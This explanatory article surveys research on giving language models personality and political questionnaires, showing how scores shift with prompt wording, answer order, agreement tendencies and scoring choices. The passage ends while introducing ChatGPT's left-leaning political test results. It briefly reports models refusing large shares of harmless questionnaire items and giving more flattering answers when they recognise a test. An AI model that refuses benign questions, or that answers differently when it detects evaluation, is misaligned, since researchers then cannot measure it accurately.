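# Claims about language models' personality and opinions that did not hold up when the test was varied

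## How is a personality or an opinion read off a language model?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots built on language models will fill in a questionnaire if asked. Since 2022, many researchers have given models the personality tests, political quizzes and opinion surveys that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, and published the scores.

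Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, reported that GPT-3.5 and Alpaca showed a personality as stable as a human's. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, then gave ChatGPT the same kind of test with three prompts, one of them taken from the earlier study. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57, 3.22 or 2.47, depending on the prompt.

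ChatGPT is not the exact model behind the original claim, which was text-davinci-003, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the method than against the particular score. It is an example of a re-examination, which is a later study that repeats a published test while varying choices the first study held fixed. Following one test statement from the page to the score helps show why such choices matter.

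### One statement, from prompt to score

The statement "feel comfortable around people" comes from a public collection of test items. It counts towards extraversion, one of the "Big Five" traits that personality psychologists commonly measure, along with openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person reads the statement and ticks a box, but to test a model, somebody has to write a prompt, a text that contains the statement and explains what to do with it.

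The prompt in Jiang and colleagues presents the statement as a description of "you" and asks how accurate it is, with five options lettered A to E that run from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". A graded set of answers like this is called a Likert scale. The second prompt that Gupta and colleagues borrowed asks how much a described person is like the model, with options numbered 1 to 5. The third has no list of options and asks for a number, where 1 means agree and 5 means disagree. A recent template, in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), introduces a psychometric questionnaire and asks for a single integer. Gupta and colleagues argue that there is no basis for calling any one of these prompts correct. On an arithmetic test, a researcher can keep whichever prompt produces the most right answers, but a question about how comfortable ChatGPT is around people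 has no right answer.

Even the spacing in a prompt can affect whether a model gives a valid answer. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 693 questions to 17 models. For one small model, Falcon-7B, adding a single space after a colon cut the share of valid answers from 100% to zero.

The options also need labels and an order. An option-order effect is a change in the answer when only the order changes. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reversed the options of the Big Five Inventory, a 44-statement questionnaire, and found that 62% of the answers changed on average over eight models. Paraphrasing the statements changed 23%. *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) points out that options can be reversed either by exchanging the descriptions, so that "Agree"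 moves from A to B, or by exchanging the labels and leaving the descriptions in place. The two methods detect different biases, because a model may favour a position in the list or a particular letter. A-bias, for example, is the tendency to choose the answer labelled "A" whatever it says.

In *LMLPA* (2024), reversing the order of the frequency words in the instruction barely changed the meaning of GPT-4-Turbo's open-ended answers. But this result covers only one model, and similarity of meaning between two sentences is a less precise measure than a score on a five-point scale.

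The researcher decides, too, whether the model may decline to take sides. The scale from A to E has a neutral middle. The prompt in Shu and colleagues asks for "Yes" or "No" and nothing else, which makes it a forced choice: a format that gives the model no way to be neutral, abstain or refuse. (Psychometricians also use the phrase for a different device, in which the respondent chooses between two statements matched for how flattering they are. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) builds a test of that sort.)

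A questionnaire statement can be given to the model alone or together with others. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tried both, while Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, put 17 to 27 shuffled statements in each prompt. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) keeps the items in their original order and repeats the whole questionnaire in independent runs. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4's Big Five scores moved towards the socially desirable end as the number of questions per prompt grew. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions with over 90% accuracy, so a long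 prompt may reveal to the model that its personality is being tested.

Researchers also differ in what they count as the model's answer. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text (a token). A setting called temperature affects which token the program picks. At zero it always takes the most likely one, and at higher settings it sometimes takes less likely ones. As an invented example, suppose the probabilities for A to E after our statement are 0.05, 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. At temperature zero the model writes "B", worth 4 points. A researcher who takes the weighted average of the first-token probabilities, without letting the model write, gets 3.25. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities and calls this the standard method, but notes that other researchers have found it to disagree with what the same models write.

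Models sometimes refuse to answer. Lee and colleagues found that their eight models refused 54% of the Big Five Inventory when they could write freely and 31% when it was multiple choice. GPT-4 and PaLM refused to take the test that Gupta and colleagues set, so they have no scores in that study. When a model refuses only some items, the researcher has to decide how to score them. If a model answers six extraversion items with a 4 and refuses four others (invented numbers again), its score is 4.0 if the researcher drops the refused items and 3.6 if the researcher counts them as neutral.

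The last step is scoring. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "Feel comfortable around people", raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "Let things proceed at their own pace", lowers it. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts each answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so that a 5 becomes a 1, and then averages the scores for all the items for the trait.

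The spread around that average is also informative. BART, an older model that Jiang and colleagues tested, scored 3.00 on openness with a standard deviation of 2.00. A model that gives the same extreme answer to every item produces this pattern when half the items are reverse-keyed, because half its scores are fives and half are ones. Jiang and colleagues treated a spread close to the human one, around 1.0, as a sign that a model had a personality. Alpaca's spreads fit this standard, ranging from 0.87 to 1.08. GPT-3.5's ranged from 1.22 to 1.76, so "human-level" was a generous description of that model even before the prompt was varied.

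A scoring error can make a model look unstable. Under the number-only prompt in Gupta and colleagues, ChatGPT's extraversion was 2.47 when 1 meant agree and 3.60 when 1 meant disagree. These scores are almost symmetric about the midpoint of 3, as are the pairs for the other four traits. This would happen if ChatGPT typed the same digits whatever they meant, or if its answers kept their meaning and nobody reversed the scale before averaging. The published averages are not enough to tell which happened. The larger finding holds either way, because reversing the scale changes 3.22 to 2.78 and 2.47 to 3.53, and neither is near 4.57.

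Opinion tests follow the same steps as personality tests, but they use political statements instead of personal ones and score answers from left to right instead of low to high. The result is a position on a political axis or a comparison with how a group of people answered.

### Sixty versions of a small test

A specification is one complete set of these choices (model, wording, answer order, labels, format, way of reading the answer, scoring). Five wordings, two answer orders, three label styles and two ways of reading the answer give 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 specifications for a single model. Varying the temperature or the treatment of refusals would multiply that number further.

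Some researchers have run much larger grids. Huang and colleagues crossed five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five label styles and two orders, for 2,500 combinations. Schwager and colleagues wrote 625 equivalent prompts for every combination of a test item and a persona (a short description of someone the model is to play) and ran them on 13 small open models. The distribution of answers shifted between two such prompts by an average of about half a point to one point on the five-point scale. In most of the models, changes to the instruction and the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrases of the statement did.

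Gupta and colleagues took their prompts from earlier personality studies, each of which had used a single prompt per model. The choice of prompt is a researcher degree of freedom, meaning a defensible choice that can change the result and often goes unreported. In a multiverse analysis, researchers try all or many of these choices and report the whole spread of results.

The choice of specification can affect a model's score. In an invented example, a model that is neither extraverted nor introverted is given ten extraversion items and always picks the second option from the top, whatever that option says.

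| Items in the test (invented example) | Score with "Very Accurate" at the top | Score with "Very Accurate" at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 8 forward-keyed, 2 reverse-keyed | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 forward-keyed, 5 reverse-keyed | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 forward-keyed, 8 reverse-keyed | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Suppose a model always picks the option in the same position, regardless of the statement. One researcher could give it a questionnaire and report that it is outgoing, while another could list the same options in reverse order and report that it is withdrawn. Neither would have done anything a reviewer would call an error. This habit is extreme, but real models come close to it. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gave a 300-item inventory to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number for every statement.

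### Noise, tilt and the wrong trait

Meyer and colleagues write the answer of model $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait the test is meant to measure, and $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The last two terms are both errors, but they behave differently.

The noise, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, raises answers as often as it lowers them, so it averages out over many answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 25 independent answers is typically off by 0.2 and the mean of 2,500 by 0.02.

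The tilt, $b_i$, pushes every answer towards the same end of the scale. After the scorer reverses the scores on reverse-keyed items, those items average $\theta - b$, while forward-keyed items average $\theta + b$. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the trait score is $\theta + (1-2p)b$. For the top left cell of the table, that is 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the 0.6 added by the tilt. The tilt cancels out when $p$ is one half, which psychologists call a balanced design.

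Another remedy is to average over answer orders, which gives an adjusted response. This corrects for a preference for a place in the list, as in the table, where the two columns average to 3.0 in every row. It doesn't correct for a tendency to agree with any statement, because a model with that tendency picks "agree" wherever it appears in the list. Only statements with opposite meanings expose this tendency. Sühr and colleagues measured it by reversing the scores on the reverse-keyed items, then subtracting their average from the average of the forward-keyed items. A program that always strongly agrees would score 4, and people average about 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, in the upper part of the human range, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. These models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

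Models' trouble with reversed statements does not seem to come only from the word "not". Shu and colleagues checked 15 models, and ten of them switched their answer at about the rate expected by chance, or less often, when a statement was changed to mean its opposite. But the models did worse when the reversal used no negating word, and Meyer and colleagues got almost the same results after removing every reverse-keyed item that contained a negation.

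Psychologists separate reliability, whether a test gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures what it should. A kitchen scale stuck at 200 grams is reliable but not valid. Meyer and colleagues gave models questionnaires in which all or almost all items were keyed in one direction, and Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency among a test's items, reached 0.85 to 0.96. Psychologists would normally take such values as evidence of a coherent trait, but on balanced questionnaires the agreement among items fell to about zero.

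Removing the tilt would still not show that the test is valid for language models. Sühr and colleagues point out that a test carries over to a new population only if the trait is related to the answers in the same way there, a condition called measurement invariance. "I feel comfortable around people" is informative about a person partly because that person has spent time around people. When the researchers had models answer a newer version of the Big Five Inventory as many different personas, the answers did not fall into the five clear groups that human answers form.

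### Four outcomes of a re-examination

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study scores a model at 3.6 on extraversion, 0.6 above the midpoint of 3, and a re-examination then runs all sixty specifications. The effect vanishes if the new scores scatter evenly around 3.0. It shrinks if the average drops to, say, 3.2 and most specifications still give scores above the midpoint. It changes sign if equally defensible choices put the model below 3. It survives with a wider range if the average stays near 3.6 while individual specifications give scores from 3.2 to 4.0.

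Choosing between labels takes some judgement. For the invented model in the table, reversing the options changes the sign of the effect, but averaging over both orders makes the effect vanish, so the label depends on whether the re-examiner reports each order separately or only the average. Results can also differ between models within one study. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) inverted the answer options of the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-question screening test. The scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell enough to change their severity class, while the score of a third model, Qwen, rose slightly.

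Among the personality tests, the best-documented result that held up is GPT-3.5-Turbo's on the Big Five Inventory. Huang and colleagues tested the model under 2,500 settings and found that its scores clustered in one region, with 77 outliers (3%), nearly all from prompts that combined digits as labels, a descending scale and either Arabic or Chinese. They called the reliability satisfactory and noted that the scores varied less across settings (standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4) than they do across people (0.7 to 0.9). But this compares one model's variation with the differences between thousands of individuals, and variation about half that size is large for a single respondent. The settings also never changed the mix of forward- and reverse-keyed statements, so a tendency to agree would have affected all 2,500 alike.

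## Do language models have a stable personality?

Claims that language models have a personality became more ambitious within about a year. *Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022) reports giving OpenAI's GPT-3 the HEXACO, a questionnaire that covers six traits instead of five. Shu and colleagues cite the paper as a case study in testing a model as one would test a person. Jiang and colleagues based their claim about GPT-3.5 and Alpaca on their own questionnaire, the Machine Personality Inventory.

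In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) argued that larger models tuned to follow instructions give reliable and valid scores on personality tests. The usual indices of reliability require many test-takers. According to Gupta and colleagues, the researchers asked PaLM, a Google model, to play many different personas and treated the answers as if they came from a population. They then computed indices such as Cronbach's alpha and checked whether the scores correlated with those from related tests.

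Gupta and colleagues compare this to having one person take a test in many roles and then declaring the test valid. That is a fair objection to any claim about PaLM's own personality, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the questionnaire can detect which personality a prompt asked for.

### One answer to every statement

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, gave the thousand-item version of the Machine Personality Inventory to five base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models had 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers listed the answer options in two orders, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate" and the reverse. People give the same answers in either order, and Song and colleagues argue that a model's answers should count only if they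 also stay the same, a requirement they call option-order symmetry.

With lettered options, no model met the criterion. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.60 on neuroticism with the options in the first order and 2.38 with them in the second. In the first order, it chose "Very Accurate", which was option A, for 98.9% of the statements. Its scores in the second order match those of a model that always chooses "Very Inaccurate", which was then option A. The model was therefore choosing option A almost regardless of what the option said. If only one order had been tested, the model would have seemed either anxious or calm, depending on the order used.

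The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the full option texts, corrected for length. All five models passed, but four did so by choosing "Very Accurate" for every statement, wherever that option stood in the list, and GPT-NeoX-20B did so by choosing "Very Inaccurate" for 99.8% of them. The four got identical scores on all five traits, although they came from three developers.

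| Trait | Share of forward-keyed items | Score for always choosing "Very Accurate" | Score for always choosing "Very Inaccurate" | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59.5% | 3.38 | 2.62 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 52.5% | 3.10 | 2.90 | 3.60 |
| Extraversion | 57% | 3.28 | 2.72 | 3.41 |
| Agreeableness | 48% | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 65.5% | 3.62 | 2.38 | 2.80 |

The shares in the table follow from the scores. "Very Accurate" earns 5 points on a forward-keyed item and 1 point on a reverse-keyed one. If a share $f$ of the items is forward-keyed, the average is

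$$5f + 1(1-f) = 1 + 4f$$

so a score of 3.38 means that $f$ is 0.595. On a perfectly balanced test the same model would score 3.0, exactly in the middle. On a test with only forward-keyed items it would score 5.0, and with only reverse-keyed items 1.0. The Machine Personality Inventory is close to balanced, which is why its scores for these models look so ordinary. On openness they fall within 0.06 of the average person. On neuroticism they are 0.82 higher, because about two thirds of the neuroticism items happen to be forward-keyed.

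Song and colleagues checked the explanation by deleting only the statement from the prompt. The models still preferred the same option, so their choice did not depend on having a statement to judge. When the researchers divided each option's probability by its probability in the prompt without the statement, the answers became more varied but again depended on the order of the options. GPT-Neo-2.7B scored 3.14 on conscientiousness in one order and 3.60 in the other. Some shifts were smaller, such as OPT-30B's change in neuroticism from 2.48 to 2.56, and scores with any noise in them are unlikely to match exactly.

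The experiment also undermines the standard that Jiang and colleagues used, which was whether a model's scores spread about as much as human scores. With lettered options, OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93% of the statements. That answer scores 2 or 4 points depending on the item's key, which gives a standard deviation of about 1, the same as for human answers. A model can therefore match the human spread while giving nearly every statement the same answer, so Alpaca's human-like spread is weak evidence of a personality on its own.

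We can't learn much about chatbots from any of this, since base models often treat a questionnaire as text to continue. Gupta and colleagues found that the base models they tried sometimes responded to a test question by writing more questions.

### What a partial tendency to agree does

Chatbots mostly read the statement, and then agree with it somewhat too often. Suppose a model's average answer is 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones, before any scores are reversed (invented numbers). It agrees that it likes parties, and it agrees a little less that it prefers to be alone. Meyer and colleagues separate the two parts of such a pattern as follows, where $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ are the two averages and $m$ is the midpoint:

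$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r) \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m$$

The model's estimated trait is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 and its estimated tilt is 3.9 − 3 = 0.9. It scores 3.3 on a balanced test, which is slightly outgoing. It scores 4.2 on a test with only forward-keyed items, but 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 on one with only reverse-keyed items, which makes it look withdrawn.

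A balanced test protects against falsely extreme scores, but a score of 3 is still ambiguous, because both a person of average extraversion and a program that agrees with everything would get it. The researcher also has to look at $\hat b$ to tell them apart.

Meyer and colleagues tested whether groups of respondents answer opposite statements consistently. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" usually disagrees with "I keep my cool", so people's average agreement with the two kinds of statement should be negatively correlated. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people but +0.68 among 56 models, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. The same contrast appeared for all five traits.

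The tilt's share of the systematic differences between respondents is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is that correlation. For neuroticism, the share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90% in models and from 9 to 16% in people. Without the five models that gave the same number throughout, the models' correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, and the tilt's share would still be more than three quarters.

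These percentages describe differences between models, so they can't show on their own whether each model has a clear trait. If every chatbot were equally and highly conscientious, the trait would contribute nothing to the differences, and the tilt would account for all of them. Meyer and colleagues' estimates count against that possibility for the group as a whole, because most models score near the midpoint on every trait. However, 46 of the 56 are open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, so this finding mostly describes models of that kind.

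The 2026 data fit poorly with the idea that the tilt comes from training chatbots to please their users. Sühr and colleagues raised that possibility in 2023, pointing out that human raters may prefer models that agree with them. But a habit of pleasing people should push all models the same way, and some lean towards the high end of the scale while others lean towards the low end.

### ChatGPT and Llama 2 under three prompts

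Gupta and colleagues tested chatbots instead of base models. They gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 a 300-item inventory with 60 items for each trait, using the three prompts described earlier and versions with the options or the scale reversed. For each model, they ran 30 statistical tests of whether two prompts gave the same distribution of scores. The tests found a difference in 29 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, and in 24, 26 and 19 for the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, respectively.

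Half of those tests are meant to measure the effect of option order, but as the paper lists them, they compare the three reversed prompts with one another, so they mostly measure the effect of wording again. The published averages do show the effect of order. Under the lettered prompt, reversing the options moved ChatGPT's extraversion from 4.57 to 4.02 and the smallest Llama's neuroticism from 3.83 to 2.58. The largest Llama's scores stayed fairly stable on this prompt, with four of the five traits moving by 0.11 or less, but its agreeableness rose from 3.47 to 4.00.

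The same averages may have been calculated without reversing the scores of reverse-keyed items, which would affect how to read all of them. Under the reversed lettered prompt, the Llama model with 13 billion parameters has a neuroticism score of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 over 60 items. Meyer and colleagues count 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items in what appears to be the same inventory. To get that result with correct scoring, the model would have had to answer "Moderately Accurate" to all 33 and "Moderately Inaccurate" to all 27. More likely, it answered "Moderately Accurate" 60 times and nobody reversed the scores. Its other four traits under this prompt have scores between 3.92 and 3.98, also with small spreads, which fits the same explanation.

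If so, the published numbers measure average agreement with the statements, and ChatGPT's 4.57 is not an extraversion score in the ordinary sense. This would also explain how ChatGPT could score 4.57 on extraversion and 4.27 on neuroticism under one prompt. The prompts would have changed how readily ChatGPT agreed, and correct scoring on a nearly balanced inventory would cancel much of the difference between 4.57 and 3.22. ChatGPT's trait scores would then be steadier than the paper suggests, but also closer to the midpoint, so they would show less of a distinct personality. The prompts would still have affected the answers themselves.

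### Opposite statements and tangled traits

Shu and colleagues asked models for one-word answers to statements from 39 questionnaires and compared four ways of changing the question. They swapped "Yes or No" for "No or Yes", replaced "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False", inserted a negation, or reversed the meaning without a negating word. Most models kept more than 70% of their answers when the order changed. Song and colleagues' result suggests that this is weak evidence of a stable personality, since a model that says yes to everything would also keep its answers. The small model BLOOMZ-1B1 was highly consistent when the labels changed but inconsistent when the meaning changed.

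Shu and colleagues counted a model as possibly having a consistent persona if it reached 0.6 on all four measures. This is a low bar, because chance is 0.5 and the researchers set the threshold by looking at the results. Only three of 15 models met it: Flan-T5-XL and the two best-known chatbots in the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The researchers also tried to help the models answer consistently by describing a character in the prompt. On average, this made answers to reversed statements less consistent, even when the description was only "You are a normal person". The exceptions were mostly questionnaires on the trait named in the prompt. For instance, a prompt about extraversion could improve consistency on the extraversion scale while reducing it on others. This result is relevant to the PaLM study, which used personas, though PaLM was not among the ten models tested here.

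Sühr and colleagues compared the models' tendency to agree against that of 1,015,342 people who took a 50-item test. GPT-4's tendency was stronger than that of 89% of them, which is high but within the normal range for a person. Tendencies as strong as GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's would be very rare in a person (p < 0.005). The study's measure is twice Meyer and colleagues' $\hat b$, so a value of 1.5 means that the average answer is 0.75 points too far towards "agree".

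The second half of their study is more directly relevant to the PaLM paper. Each model answered a 60-item Big Five test as 100 different personas. The answers did not form the five groups of items found in human data, and reverse-keyed items mostly did not move in the opposite direction from forward-keyed ones. GPT-4 showed some separation between the two kinds of items, while the other two models showed none when each item had its own prompt.

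To measure the mismatch, the researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well data fit a grouping of items specified in advance. A score of at least 0.95 on one index of fit, the CFI, counts as acceptable. When the analysis allowed each trait three narrower components (such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion), human answers scored 0.90 and GPT-4's scored 0.55 at best, so both missed the threshold. In a simpler analysis with one component for each trait, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4. The human data reached or nearly reached acceptable levels once the analysis included a general tendency to agree, but that version produced no solution for the models' answers.

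Cronbach's alpha was high despite these problems. With earlier questions and answers left in the prompt, it was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for humans. But alpha can be interpreted as reliability only if the items fit the assumed structure, and here they did not.

Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that PaLM's figures were even higher. They suggest this may be because the PaLM study used 300 items, and longer tests tend to have higher reliability, or because PaLM is better at simulating a population. None of these re-examinations has scores for PaLM, so they weaken the type of evidence behind the PaLM claim but don't contradict its numbers.

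### More desirable answers in longer prompts

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* found that GPT-4's scores became more desirable (more agreeable and less neurotic, for example) as each prompt included more questions. Balancing the items does not correct this drift. When the researchers worded every item so that agreement raised the trait score, going from one question per prompt to 20 still shifted the scores by an average of 0.76 points, which is 1.15 standard deviations of the human population, or roughly the average difference between two people picked at random.

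The rewording rules out a growing tendency to agree. Every item was worded so that agreeing raised the trait's score, so more agreement would have raised neuroticism along with the other traits. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, the shift toward desirable answers changes $\theta$ but not $b$, so a scorer who corrects for agreement will still count the whole shift as personality.

Several models also gave more desirable answers to a single question when the prompt identified it as part of a personality survey. People do this too, and psychologists treat it as a distortion because they assume there is a truer answer behind the flattering one. It is less clear what the truer answer would be for a chatbot trained to sound considerate and calm. One could reasonably argue that the desirable profile is GPT-4's personality and that putting more questions in the prompt brings it out. In that case,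 the size of the trait depends on how many questions share the prompt, and a published score means little unless the paper gives that number.

### The evidence for consistency

Huang and colleagues put 17 to 27 items in every prompt, close to the 20 that produced the large shift in GPT-4. Their 2,500 settings therefore don't test how GPT-3.5-Turbo scores when given one statement at a time. They did vary more factors than anyone else in this debate, and their five instructions include all three prompts that Gupta and colleagues used.

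The study reports that no single factor mattered much. The average score under one option differed from the average under all the others by more than 0.15 in only 7 of 135 comparisons. The study also repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, and the scores did not change significantly, even though OpenAI replaced the model with a newer version during that time. It also reports consistency for GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

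The 135 comparisons are averages over hundreds of settings, though, and most researchers use only one. For extraversion, the standard deviation across settings was 0.4. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, scores from two randomly chosen settings will differ by about 0.45 on average. So two researchers who each use one of Huang and colleagues' settings will usually get similar scores, but those scores will often differ in the first decimal place.

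Huang and colleagues disagree with Gupta and colleagues partly because they apply different standards. Gupta and colleagues test whether two prompts produce the same distribution of answers, and with 60 items for each trait, even a modest difference is enough to fail that test. Huang and colleagues test whether a model's scores vary less across settings than scores vary across people. ChatGPT's drop in extraversion from 4.57 to 4.02 would fail the first standard but meet the second, since extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 among people.

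The choice of standard can't explain the gap between 4.57 and 2.47, which is more than two human standard deviations. The gap is probably related to differences in procedure. Huang and colleagues used a 44-item test with many items in each prompt, while Gupta and colleagues asked about one item at a time and seem not to have reversed the scores for reverse-keyed items.

Whether variation across people is the right comparison depends on what the score is for. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. If real differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, as for people, and the choice of setting adds an error of 0.4, the reliability of one score is

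$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.84$$

which most psychologists would accept. Now suppose that real differences between chatbots have a standard deviation of only 0.3 (an invented figure). With the same error, the reliability falls to 0.36. The measurement would be good enough to say that GPT-3.5-Turbo gives different answers from a typical introvert, and too noisy to say that it is more extraverted than Gemini.

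### Situations instead of self-descriptions

Lee and colleagues wrote a new test, TRAIT, in response to the failures of human questionnaires. They started with 71 items from two human questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on the Dark Triad of antisocial traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). They used GPT-4 to expand these into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, and then into 8,000 situations using a large database of everyday events.

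One extraversion question is about someone who walks to clear their head and finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful. The model chooses among four pieces of advice, two of which suit a person high in the trait and two a person low in it. Two psychology professionals who checked 200 of the items could tell the high options from the low ones 97.5% of the time. The model doesn't have to agree or disagree with anything, so a tendency to agree cannot affect the score. To correct for a preference for options in certain positions, the researchers present the options in two orders and average the probabilities.

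| Average over eight models | Big Five Inventory | TRAIT (Big Five part) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when writing freely | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Answers that changed with option order | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Answers that changed with the prompt | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Answers that changed with a paraphrase | 22.9% | 24.5% |

The drop in refusals is the clearest gain. A third of the answers still depended on the order of the options, so the averaging is necessary, and paraphrasing affected TRAIT slightly more than it affected the old questionnaire. Lee and colleagues also tested an older set of 8,000 yes-or-no self-descriptions written by a language model. Its sensitivity, averaged over the three kinds of change, was 30.3%, compared with 29.8% for TRAIT. TRAIT's realistic situations may therefore matter less for reliability than the move away from a five-point scale, where an answer has more ways to change.

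When the researchers told models to be high or low in a trait, TRAIT scores moved in the instructed direction in 77.5% of cases, compared with 45% for the Big Five Inventory.

Models differ widely on TRAIT, where a score is the percentage of choices that fit the high end of a trait. GPT-4 scored 86 on agreeableness and Claude Sonnet 87. Five chatbots averaged 9.3 on the Dark Triad and 32.8 on extraversion, while four base models averaged 27.0 and 46.9. Those two groups differ in more than their training, but Lee and colleagues also tested a single model at different stages of training. Teaching Llama 2 7B to follow instructions raised its agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered its extraversion by the same amount. Further training on people's or models' preferences between answers changed agreeableness by only 0.6 points. The instruction data contained more examples of high than of low agreeableness,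 and more of low than of high extraversion, so the traits plausibly came from that data.

This is the best evidence that chatbots differ in something a personality test can detect, but it concerns averages over many situations, and single answers are much less steady. The test presents each description of behaviour in five situations. For agreeableness, 51.9% of the descriptions produced a three-to-two split between high and low answers. Five tosses of a fair coin split that way 62.5% of the time. Answers for narcissism were far more uniform, with 61.2% of the descriptions producing the same answer in all five situations. Lee and colleagues rightly point out that people also adapt to circumstances, but the variation makes "agreeable" a rather weak guide to what a model will advise in any one case.

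A model that chose whichever answers looked best would also produce this profile. TRAIT's options rule out a tendency to agree with statements as the explanation, but not a tendency to choose socially desirable answers, because the considerate option is usually easy to recognise. This may not matter for predicting what advice a chatbot will give, unless the model behaves differently when it does not recognise the question as a test.

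### Stability under which changes?

Meyer and colleagues found that models answer less consistently on balanced questionnaires, and this also held when they changed the test. They varied the order of the options, how the answer was read and whether earlier items stayed visible, and the pattern appeared in all ten conditions. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, the correlation between balance and consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. This is compatible with the steady scores that Huang and colleagues report, because Huang's team used the same mix of items in every setting.

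Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once using only its answers to forward-keyed items and once using only its answers to reverse-keyed items. The two profiles nearly match for the average person but differ for models, with substantial gaps even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The gaps were larger on tests of risk-taking than on tests of personality, perhaps because the training text contains more about personality questionnaires and how people answer them.

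A claim of stable personality looks most defensible for the better commercial models. On an index where the average person's tilt is 0.09, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open ones 0.48. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models' tilt was no larger than the median person's. GPT-4 and Claude also scored high on these traits in TRAIT, so the results of two quite different methods are consistent with a real profile there. However, ten models are too few for firm statistics. Among the open models, the tilt shrank only weakly as the number of parameters grew, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

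Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative to writing balanced questionnaires, though nobody has tested it yet. The researcher would keep the statements but reverse the answer scale for half of them, so that a preference for high numbers or late positions cancels out. This would catch a model like GPT-NeoX-20B, which chose A whatever A meant when the options were lettered, but not the four models that chose the words "Very Accurate" wherever they appeared in the list.

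## Was ChatGPT's left-wing score produced by the way it was tested?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by December the researcher David Rozado had published a blog post about its scores on political quizzes. Other researchers soon ran similar tests, many of them using the Political Compass Test (PCT). It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children". The respondent answers each with "Strongly disagree", "Disagree", "Agree" or "Strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then scores the respondent from −10 to +10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. ChatGPT usually came out on the libertarian left.

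### The claims of 2023 and 2024

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte tested ChatGPT on more than the PCT in *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023). They gave it 630 statements, most of them from German and Dutch voting advice applications, which are websites that tell voters which party they agree with most. They found that ChatGPT's answers overlapped by more than 72% with those of the Green parties in both countries, according to Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025).

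Rozado expanded his blog post into *The political biases of ChatGPT* (2023), for which he added "please choose one of the following" to every prompt. In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), he gave 24 models 11 political tests and found that the models consistently leaned left.

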